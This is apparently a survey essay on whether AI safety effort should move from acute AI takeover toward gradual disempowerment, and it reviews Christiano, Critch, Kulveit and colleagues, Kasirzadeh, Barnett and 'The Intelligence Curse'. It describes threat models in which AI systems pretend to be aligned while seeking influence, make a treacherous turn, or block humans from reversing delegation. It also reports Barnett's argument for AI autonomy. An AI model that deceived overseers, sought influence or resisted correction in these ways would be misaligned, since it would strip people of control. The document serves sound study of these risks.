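# Should AI safety resources shift toward gradual disempowerment and away from acute AI takeover?

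## Sudden and slow loss of control: the argument from 2019 to 2024

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of it deals with existential risk, the chance of an outcome that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The field is small, and the people who fund it and work in it have to choose among several accounts of how such an outcome could happen. Some expect AI systems to seize control, while others expect people to hand it over gradually, for reasons that look sensible at each step. The two dangers call for different work. Finding out whether a model deceives its developers takes machine-learning researchers with access to the model, while keeping ordinary people influential in an automated economy also takes economists, historians and political scientists. Most of the money and talent that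 goes to one danger is unavailable for the other.

### The terms and two distinctions

Acute AI takeover and gradual disempowerment are two threat models, or step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm would come about. In an acute takeover, AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend seize control relatively suddenly. Gradual disempowerment, a term popularised by a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is the slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. It requires no coordinated seizure of power. According to *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, it could happen even if developers prevent power-seeking AI, meaning AI that tries to gain influence or resources beyond what its task and its users allow. The same resources could also go toward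 preventing a third threat, AI-enabled coups, in which one person or a small group seizes power with AI in place of human supporters.

Much of the dispute is about intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or developer wants. When there is one AI and one person, researchers also call this single-single alignment. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, and it can serve a user whose wishes are bad for everyone else.

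Discussions of these risks often conflate two distinctions. The first is whether control is lost suddenly or gradually, and the second is whether some person or machine is seeking power or control slips away without anyone planning it. An AI could deliberately pursue power over fifteen years, and a catastrophe that nobody intended can happen very fast. The usual labels add to the confusion. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios*, for example, defines a takeover as having happened once AI systems with undesirable goals make the most consequential decisions about the future, however long that took.

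### Christiano's whimper and bang

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known early account of slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators was probably wrong, and described two other ways AI could go wrong.

He called one of them "going out with a whimper", and it starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, see which ones work, and improve. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because success can't be measured quickly. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it suits the first task far better than the second. It will therefore widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about,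 such as reported crimes and actual crimes, or wealth on paper and real control over resources.

Institutions will pursue proxies, measurable stand-ins for their real goals. Companies will pursue profit until most of it comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces will reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. For a while people will notice the flaws in these proxies and fix them. As the economy grows more complicated, the fixes will also become too hard for humans to work out, and people will hand the job to systems that themselves optimise something measurable. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really will be getting richer, and well-informed observers will disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, so there may never be a moment when everyone recognises the problem. Eventually humans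 will lose any real ability to influence where their society goes.

The "bang" starts with training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. An AI that seeks influence will score well, because doing what its trainers want is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. One reason to worry is that influence is useful for many different goals. But training changes a system in small steps, and may give it roughly the right aims before it is clever enough to scheme. Once influence-seeking takes hold, it is hard to remove, because screening for systems that seem nice also rewards those that only pretend to be.

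Such systems behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a few failures, which spread from one automated system to the next until society can no longer recover. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperation. Careful engineering can even hide the danger, because developers who promptly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one.

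The two halves only roughly match "slow" and "sudden". The bang follows a long quiet period, and Christiano allowed for a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. In an interview with Filan (2021), he described the speed as depending partly on how people respond. By default, he expected the world to drift out of human control, leaving humanity like a very rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. If people pushed back hard against the same misaligned systems, he expected violent conflict.

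He also explained why they might not be able to undo the delegation. No other way of getting things done would be nearly as efficient, and if 100 billion human-level AI systems worked beside 10 billion people, the systems could stop the people from reversing it. He put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10 to 20 percent of the future's value. That figure is an average that includes worlds where alignment succeeds. He thought a complete failure would lose nearly all of the value.

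Christiano presented both the slow "whimper" and the sudden "bang" as results of failing to solve intent alignment. A funder who accepted the whole post had no reason to split a budget between them, because the same research would address both.

There is a good case that the whimper scenario is not an existential risk. Each AI in it runs a small part of the world, and different owners deploy these systems years apart and for different purposes. If an AI-run company used up too much oxygen, an AI working for a newspaper would have strong reason to expose it, and courts and legislators would have time to act. YouTube's recommendation algorithm at first maximised clicks, and the company later modified it to learn from human feedback. Because the failures would have different effects and happen at different times, they are unlikely to combine to cause extinction.

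A catastrophe can be existential without causing extinction. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also applies the term to slow-moving cases, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a delayed catastrophe occurs at its point of no return. A permanent loss of human influence could count even if everyone stayed alive and well fed. For this argument to hold, there must be a reason why people could not regain their influence. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, offered five mechanisms, including dependence on AI systems and opposition to attempts to take influence away from them. In addition, newspapers and courts can help people regain influence only while humans still control those institutions.

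This keeps the whimper on the list, but dependence only makes it hard to change course, and societies do sometimes make hard changes. Opposition to the change is the stronger mechanism. If it comes from the AI systems themselves, they are already seeking power, and the whimper has become the bang. If it comes from people who profit from the systems, the problem is political, and better alignment research may do little about it.

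### Critch's production web

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed competition as another reason why people could not turn back. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells the story of an economy that slowly closes to humans.

In Critch's scenario, several technology companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do almost all of their job. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated firms negotiate and close deals faster than the rest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade heavily with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. This network, which Critch calls the production web, can run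 without input from companies outside it. One member develops an engineering version of the software that can upgrade the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these firms.

Customers see nothing wrong, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. Human-managed banks are too slow for the web, so its firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Courts can do little, because antitrust cases require harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the web's facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs, so the firms no longer have to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen,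 which people need but machines don't, gradually run out.

Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and the strict ones relax their rules or become less important. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends toward its result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. One person may wander off and catch up, and leaders and followers may trade places, but the group still arrives.

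In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going even if one company is shut down or realigned, because another company can take over its role. Critch therefore wanted to reduce that pressure and design more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other, alongside work on individual AI systems. Such a process can also be fast. In his "flash war" scenario, two countries connect their weapons-monitoring systems to automatic retaliation, each meaning only to deter the other, but one system malfunctions and everyone dies.

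In the comments under the post, Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned firm could automate, trade and grow as fast as any other and still use the proceeds as its owners wished. Its AI chief executive could foresee the outcome, explain it to the board and help look for a way to avoid it, since it would be ruinous for the shareholders too. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure oxygen as other systems worked to build factories.

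Critch replied that the boards themselves would tell their AI systems to stop checking in with them, because consultation slows a company down. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano still called this misalignment, because a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want was, for him, a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

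This disagreement is partly over a word, but also over how much a firm loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it loses very little. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99 percent of their income, and one owner reinvests only 95 percent. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown ten-thousandfold, that owner's share will have fallen by about half. (If growth is simply proportional to the reinvestment rate, the fall is a little under a third.) Critch agreed that the long-run loss was tiny but thought the danger came earlier. He argued that a business culture that drops human checks slightly sooner gains an edge too small to provoke regulators, its rivals copy it, and the small steps add up. Christiano asked for a concrete case of how that culture would outcompete others, and the exchange ended without one that satisfied him.

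Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, made a similar argument to Christiano's, but about politics. He argued that a handful of powers dominate the world economy, and that their governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than imminent extinction. Aligned AI advisers would warn these governments in time to act. He conceded that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10 percent chance this century to a race in which rival cultures give up control over their technology until humanity dies out, and at most about 3 percent to a world takeover by a single power.

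Christiano has the better argument about the story as Critch wrote it. Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters, tuned to yield productive business practices, which is hard to read as anything but misalignment. Christiano's reply is weaker where it infers that people who foresee the danger could escape it, because a board can believe its adviser's warning and still be unable to leave the race on its own.

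This was already an argument about resources. Critch wanted capable newcomers to work on bargaining and cooperation, because trillion-dollar companies were already trying to make their AI systems do what the companies wanted. He did not ask alignment researchers to change jobs. Christiano thought alignment research was the easier way to make progress on the same danger.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

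In Christiano's whimper and Critch's production web, society prospers for years while people lose control of it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a society that deteriorates instead. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. In her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers in AI ethics already study these smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, mass surveillance and job loss.

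The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance begins in one subsystem, such as the economy, and spreads to others, such as politics and the military. Feedback amplifies it. For example, a government that steps up surveillance meets resistance, responds with more surveillance, and weakens its democratic institutions. Each round leaves society less able to correct the next. Past a critical threshold, the whole system collapses under a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed.

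Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and distrust hampers every effort to restore order. Governments are too occupied with domestic problems to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

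Under this hypothesis, damage builds slowly until a quick final loss. The hypothesis is also broader than gradual disempowerment, because criminals, terrorists and governments use AI to do much of the harm, and the final loss comes when institutions stop working, whoever controls them.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This connection explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the pandemic is an awkward example because economies recovered from it. Her argument better supports the weaker reading she also offers, in which accumulated harms could be catastrophic without being existential.

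She proposes a different approach to governance for each hypothesis. Decisive risks call for central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict protocols and a coordinated emergency response. Accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole financial system. She would combine the two approaches in a tiered system.

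Kasirzadeh asks for "equal attention" to how social harms compound, and sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair case for studying the accumulative hypothesis, but justifying an equal division of effort would also require some estimate of how likely each path is and how much another researcher could do about each. She lists measuring accumulative risk among the unsolved problems and suggests computer simulations of the feedback loops as the next step.

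## January 2025: the case for gradual disempowerment, and whether aligned AI would prevent it

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down. In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues described a future in which institutions keep working but stop serving people. They argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary, incremental improvements in AI could bring this about.

### The argument

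1. People influence the economy, the state and culture on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. That need is much of the reason why institutions serve people as well as they do.
2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Institutions then need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
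3. Competition punishes those who hold back. Organisations that keep humans in roles AI can fill better lose ground to organisations that don't.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI pursues those rewards more effectively than humans did.
5. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws and opinions let them replace more workers.
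6. Eventually people can't win their influence back. Keeping humans alive and well takes a great deal of land, energy and other resources, so humanity could die out once nothing powerful has a reason to provide them.

In the economy, people would lose influence as they lose wages. Workers spend what they earn, so companies make what workers want. If AI does the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and companies make what the owners want instead. Everyone else can still choose among products but has less and less to spend.

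For the state, the mechanism is tax. A government that lives on income tax needs people who are able and willing to work, so it has reason not to antagonise them. A government that lives on taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares it to a rentier state, which depends less on taxpayers because it gets its money from a source such as oil. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, later suggested to 80,000 Hours that if a universal basic income were citizens' only income, many would become full-time activists, because the only way left to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more.

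One critic thought that rulers treat ordinary people well more because they need soldiers than because they need taxes. On this view, rulers began to do so when firearms made mass armies worth having, and they will stop when AI weapons make such armies useless. One of the paper's authors replied that one kind of power can be used to gain another, since a state that doesn't need its taxpayers can hire mercenaries to suppress them.

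In culture, people may come to depend on AI for their understanding of the world. Duvenaud expected people to notice that AI systems are biased but rely on them anyway, as they do with Wikipedia, because almost nobody will have a better source. They would then form their opinions about how much to hand over to AI largely from what AI tells them.

The argument about the state has the best evidence, because rentier states exist. But even they need human soldiers and officials, so they show only part of what the authors fear. The claims about culture are mostly prediction. The whole argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies this assumption in both this paper and Kasirzadeh's. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people for much of the work, the second step would fail, and most of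 the others would fail as a result.

### How much the authors ask for

Kulveit and colleagues make the strong claims that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They make a milder request, for technical research and governance that specifically address the slow erosion of human influence, and repeat it in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version they published at a machine-learning conference that July. In the January paper, they never ask anyone to take money or people away from work on AI takeover.

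A commenter asked what fraction of work should go to gradual disempowerment and what fraction to the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to seize control. Duvenaud gave no fractions, but said that work on the treacherous turn was still underfunded in absolute terms and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He added that the two might need somewhat different skills, which would limit how much they compete for the same people. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that August, reports that Duvenaud put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent.

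The same commenter raised a harder problem, which Duvenaud's reply did not address. If the danger is that millions of people will see what is happening and still fail to change it, a tiny field that spends perhaps $100 million a year, years before the problem is visible, would seem to have even less chance. The commenter compared the field to a small group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic decline of 2020. This is a good reason to doubt that early campaigning would achieve much, but a weaker objection to early research, because a discipline with few projects ready to fund needs time to develop more.

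The two causes may be partly complementary. In another exchange, one of the authors told a critic that much of his interest in gradual disempowerment came from thinking that it makes takeover more likely. He compared it to a race between AI developers, which raises the risk of takeover by pushing everyone to cut corners, but thought its effect was more general. An AI that wants power has less to do if people have already given AI systems control of budgets, factories and security. Some of the money spent on keeping humans influential would then also protect against takeover. But the author admitted that the paper hardly develops the connection, and nobody in the exchange tried to show that such spending would prevent takeover as cheaply as work aimed at takeover itself.

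### Would aligned AI be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could make AI systems intent-aligned at little extra cost. People with such systems would ask them for advice, and the systems would warn them if they were about to lose power and help them keep it. At least some humans would therefore stay in control. Christiano had made much the same argument to Critch four years earlier. Greenblatt did worry that a few people would use AI to gain far more power than everyone else, but he thought that scenario was different from the paper's and needed different remedies.

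Suppose a shipping company's AI warns the board that if the company keeps automating at the present rate, within three years the directors will no longer be able to understand or overrule what the company does. If Greenblatt is right, the directors ask what they can do, and the AI finds a plan that keeps them in charge. But the plan does nothing for the clerks and dockworkers the company has replaced, so most people could still lose their influence.

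Duvenaud agreed that aligning AI with its designers' intentions might be enough. But he was unsure how hard it would be to escape a race to the bottom, in which each competitor gives up something it values to keep pace with the others. If coordination is easy, people may be fine. If it is hard, they may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The shipping directors and their rivals would then be stuck like the boards in Critch's production web, even if they had been clearly warned.

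The AI advisers might negotiate a way out for all of them. Duvenaud said his crux was whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together, and that he wasn't certain of the answer. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to bind themselves to threats. The less sophisticated ones might also refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

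He also compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city and have loyal human representatives there. Other humans in the city care only about their own growth and security, and create wealth faster than the representatives can. Bids and taxes on forest land keep rising. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they go bankrupt paying rent. The analogy depends on the humans who don't work for any monkey, and if every AI answered to some person, it isn't obvious what would fill that role.

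Kulveit answered that institutions would. Companies and governments build and use most AI, and an AI that is aligned to an institution may not be aligned to the people who nominally run it. He thought that people close to AI development partly delude themselves about how much control they have, and even about who "we" are when they talk of aligning AI with us. In the shipping company, the AI might take its instructions from growth targets and internal rules that have built up over many years. Under those rules, the directors' loss of control might not count as a problem, and the AI would then have no reason to warn them.

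In Duvenaud's political version of this, a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want the AI's constitution, the document that sets out its values, to put world peace first, and others want it to favour the national interest. The AI ends up with a muddle of both, and factions compete to edit the document. Eventually the AI serves the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised.

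Another critic pointed out that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, yet companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests. This is evidence against Kulveit's view, but it comes from companies that still depend on human managers and staff, and the paper predicts that this dependence will end. Kulveit's reply is the most damaging to Greenblatt's argument because it challenges the premise that the AI works for a person who wants to keep power.

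David Krueger, another co-author, replied, as Critch had, that waiting for humans to decide puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. If the shipping directors insist on approving every price and route, they will lose business to a company that lets its AI decide in seconds. They could instead let the AI act immediately and keep the right to overrule it, which has little downside as long as the AI remains obedient. But this doesn't work for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as a merger. The directors would also have to spend time regularly checking that the AI was still obedient. Krueger's point is therefore weak for routine business but much stronger for the few decisions that determine who is in charge.

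Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was undecided and argued both sides. For the pessimistic side, he proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't supply it. A shipping director may want above all to avoid disruption, and so may never ask about the company's long-term future. An AI that respects this wish is still intent-aligned, even if the director later loses everything and regrets it. Developers could build an AI that gives more weight to the wishes people would endorse on reflection, and it would insist on warning the board about the company's long-term future. But then the developers would have decided which of the directors' wishes count, and the AI would be designed to change the directors' minds. Kulveit also worried that an AI could steer a person's conflicting values in almost any direction,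 though he admitted that existing systems handle such conflicts surprisingly sanely.

One commenter replied to Byrnes that people who ignore good advice will lose influence to other humans who take it. If only 1 percent of people listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold, but not to zero. Companies whose directors heeded the warning would survive in the same way, provided that doing so didn't ruin them, which again depends on the cost Duvenaud was asking about.

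The critic who had brought up shareholders wanted a simple story of how power ends up with AI systems and not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, including how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power and why no politician would win an election by pointing out that everyone was starving. In the same exchange, the author who had linked gradual disempowerment to takeover said he expected legal rights for AI to be the first and most important change. That is a possible route, but the paper's argument depends on it, or something like it, more than its authors acknowledged. Without it, the mechanisms they describe lead more naturally to rule by a few people than to a world in which no human is in charge.

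### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour, thought that AI systems should have such rights. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questioned the assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. When the gradual disempowerment paper appeared three weeks later, he asked its authors whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be a good thing.

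His example was the aristocracy, which lost influence during the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the whole economy was growing, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise hold a shrinking share of power and still prosper by trading with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. Those systems might also have interests that matter morally, and a world that served only humans would then neglect those interests.

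Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property. Retired people live comfortably on savings, investments and government welfare without working. He also argued that people don't need to be powerful to be safe. The rest of humanity could easily overpower any one person, but the law protects that person, and it could protect humans from AI systems too.

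Turner doubted that such laws could bind a superintelligent AI, and asked whether chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their habitat. He also pointed out that humans can live off their property in the long run only if they earn as good a return on their capital as AI systems do. If AI systems invest better, they will eventually own nearly everything. Duvenaud's monkeys with index funds have the same problem. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud drew the opposite lesson from the aristocrats, who owned the land and still missed out on the new wealth.

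Barnett is right that a smaller share of power is not a catastrophe in itself. A rich minority can live well under laws it doesn't control. But his examples come from societies in which humans write and enforce the laws, and retired people are safe partly because their children vote and everyone else expects to grow old. He needs a reason to think the law would still protect humans after they lost their influence over it. In a later discussion, he said he would consider it bad if AI systems left large numbers of people destitute, but he expected so much abundance that welfare, charity, dividends and a few jobs reserved for humans would provide for everyone. Abundance would make this support affordable, but someone would still have to choose to provide it. Duvenaud, responding to the same line of argument, said the question is whether whoever takes over will include humans in their moral circle.

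In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) offers one way to make that more likely. The blogger argues that humans should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics, because such systems could be wiser and more virtuous than people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise holds that a handover to aligned AI could be very good. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of many efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment, since they could also prevent a good handover, but also fears a world in which amoral, profit-maximising AI systems control most resources, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. The blogger's conditions for a handover include strong evidence that the AI systems are not secretly scheming and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running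 a company. A funder who accepted this argument would have reason to pay for alignment research first, since without it nobody could tell whether a handover was safe.

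## April 2025: "The Intelligence Curse" and the objection that job loss is a secondary risk

Bentham's Bulldog feared amoral AI systems that control most resources. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worried more about the governments and companies that would own such systems. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they argue that once AI produces these organisations' wealth, the people who run them will lose their reason to invest in anyone else.

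### How people would lose their bargaining power

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A technology company that competes for engineers, for example, pays them well and may offer perks such as laundry service. If AI does the work, the financial reason to look after people disappears.

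Drago and Laine expect job losses to begin at the bottom of large office-based companies, in a process they call pyramid replacement. In their example, a system released in 2030 does any junior employee's task 20 percent faster and 10 percent better, for $10,000 a year. Most companies first stop hiring graduates, and promotions and departures gradually empty the lowest layer. Later, they use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs. Each new system replaces workers one layer higher, until only the top executives remain. Eventually, a few boards replace them too. Drago and Laine call that last step their most speculative, and they expect regulation, unions and the value of personal contact to slow the process.

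Exceptional people would lose their leverage as well. An investor today has to find a gifted founder or researcher, who is hard to recognise and often can't be won over with money. With AI, anyone who can afford the chips could run copies of the best researcher. Money would then buy results more directly than it does now, and people who started without it would have few ways to rise. In the best case Drago and Laine describe, everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change anything. In the worst, competition for power and money slowly drives humanity extinct.

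### Norway and the resource curse

Kulveit and colleagues had compared a government funded by AI to a rentier state, and Drago and Laine make this comparison central to their argument. The "resource curse" is economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine explain it largely by incentives, since a ruler who lives on oil revenue earns nothing extra by building a school. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day.

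They also cite a closer comparison, by the researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which shows that the curse is not automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think such differences depend on how much rulers fear being overthrown. This does little to reassure Drago and Laine, because a ruler can return to repression when the threat passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones might remove the threat permanently.

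Norway is the best evidence that a country can escape the resource curse. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and the public has clearly benefited. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and mostly honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline.

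When Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to be useful examples, and that the textbook account never proves that good institutions alone saved Norway. Drago replied with passages from scholarly work. One was Terry Lynn Karl's argument that the source of a state's revenue shapes what kind of state it becomes. Another described how nineteenth-century Peru grew rich on guano, abolished other taxes and put off modernising its finances. Karl made an exception for countries that had done substantial state-building before the resource arrived, and Norway fits that exception.

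The commenter is right that two countries aren't enough to isolate a cause. But according to *Resources and Responsiveness*, political economists widely agree that a country's domestic institutions are crucial, even though they disagree about what produces the resource curse.

Norway is still only a partial test of what AI would do. Drago and Laine put oil at only about 30 percent of the state's revenue. Norwegians still do most of the country's work, and the state needs them as soldiers, nurses and officials. Norway shows that voters can keep control of a windfall while the government depends on them for much else, but no country has yet tried this when the government depends on them for almost nothing. Drago and Laine expect AI to be harder to resist than oil for this reason, and also because AI won't run out, whereas Saudi Arabia has begun to diversify its economy partly because the oil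 age may end.

If institutions have to be strong before the windfall, as Norway's example suggests, money spent on them early may achieve more than money spent after people have lost their jobs. That is a reason to start early even if the danger is distant, but it doesn't show that strengthening institutions deserves more money than preventing takeover.

### Avert, diffuse and democratise

Drago and Laine's programme has three parts, and the first is itself work on acute risks. To *avert* catastrophes, they want research on alignment and on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even if AI systems are misaligned. They also want stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated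 COVID-19 vaccines.

Drago and Laine also have a political reason for this. After a disaster, governments would probably put advanced AI under central control, and whoever controlled it would no longer need other people. They therefore oppose proposals to run AI development as a single national project or to give a global regulator power over it. Kasirzadeh, by contrast, wanted central control for sudden risks. A funder can support alignment research under either view, but governance work meant to prevent one danger could make the other worse.

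To *diffuse* AI, "The Intelligence Curse" proposes first building tools that make workers more productive without replacing them. It expects people who work with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few years, and aims to extend that period so that more people can acquire savings, skills and a share of the AI economy. Later, each person would have AI agents closely aligned to their own wishes, and these agents would earn them an income that the state could tax. The paper also proposes banning AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. This would partly block legal rights for AI, which one "Gradual Disempowerment" co-author thought was the most important route to disempowerment.

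Drago and Laine also argue that wide access to AI makes takeover harder, because a rogue system would face more capable opponents. They concede that the argument fails if the system can improve itself extremely quickly, in which case the priority is to make sure nobody creates it.

To *democratise* institutions, "The Intelligence Curse" proposes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that track what governments do. It also proposes that governments prepare to share the proceeds of automation, for instance through public funds that own stakes in highly automated companies.

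The weakest part is the long-term plan for diffusion. Drago and Laine admit that human augmentation is not a permanent fix. Once it stops working, a person's agents would earn money from the person's judgement and local knowledge, but better AI may replace those too. If it does, the person would live off property, as Barnett proposed, and would need the law to protect it. In the long term, the plan therefore depends mostly on democratic institutions, which Drago and Laine themselves doubt would stay stable without economic incentives behind them.

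### If AI can do every job, is it already too dangerous?

The commenter who doubted the Norway comparison also objected, more basically, that an AI able to run the whole economy must already be dangerous, because it could do the work of companies capable of making military, chemical or biological weapons. The commenter thought Drago and Laine were assuming that progress would stop once AI could take every job but before it could do serious harm. The commenter instead expected companies to push on toward superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, without understanding how it works, and to produce systems that nobody could control and that would "get rid of us". The commenter therefore had trouble worrying about jobs.

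Laine answered "Exactly!" to the point about danger. He said he and Drago expected AI to keep improving after it took people's jobs, without the jobs coming back, which was why their programme included work on catastrophes. They had written about catastrophe more than extinction because their main audience was outside LessWrong and they could argue for alignment research without the stronger claim.

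Laine then conceded that if misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in 2027, job loss, gradual disempowerment and coups would never happen. But he argued that such a superintelligence might not arrive at once. People might use AI to seize power, or AI might quickly make humans obsolete and leave states fighting one another with little concern for the people caught in between. In those cases, he wrote, it would be a failure of dignity if "literally no one worked on those threat models".

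The commenter also has to assume that an AI able to kill everyone would try to. It would not necessarily do so, just as engineers at a chemical plant could poison the nearby town but don't. If alignment works, the AI's dangerous abilities serve whoever controls it, and ordinary people have even less bargaining power than Drago and Laine's account of jobs alone would suggest.

The higher the chance of takeover, the more the objection should reduce spending on economic displacement. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder puts that chance at 20 percent, and the chance of a permanent intelligence curse at 40 percent if there is no takeover. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent. Cutting the chance of the curse by one percentage point raises this figure by 0.8 points, compared with a full point if there were no takeover risk, so that risk removes only a fifth of the benefit.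 A 95 percent chance of takeover would remove nearly all of it. The commenter seems to expect a takeover risk close to that.

In the first case, a one-point cut in takeover risk would raise the chance of avoiding both outcomes by only 0.6 points, because the curse would still occur later in some of the worlds that avoided takeover. This calculation treats the two outcomes as equally bad, but many people would consider extinction much worse than rule by an oligarchy. The funder would also need to know how much a given sum could reduce each risk.

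Laine's reply therefore justifies giving these threats some resources, but not most of them. A handful of researchers would be enough to avoid the failure he describes, and Kulveit and colleagues were already working on these threats. His list also included coups, so someone could accept his whole reply and still devote no resources to job loss.

### Would coups, propaganda or lobbying come first?

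Another commenter, who had only skimmed the essays, thought they put far too much weight on weak or slow economic effects. If humanity lost control for some reason other than misaligned AI, the commenter expected the cause to be an AI-enabled coup, AI propaganda or AI-enabled lobbying. These might need quite different policies from economic weakness.

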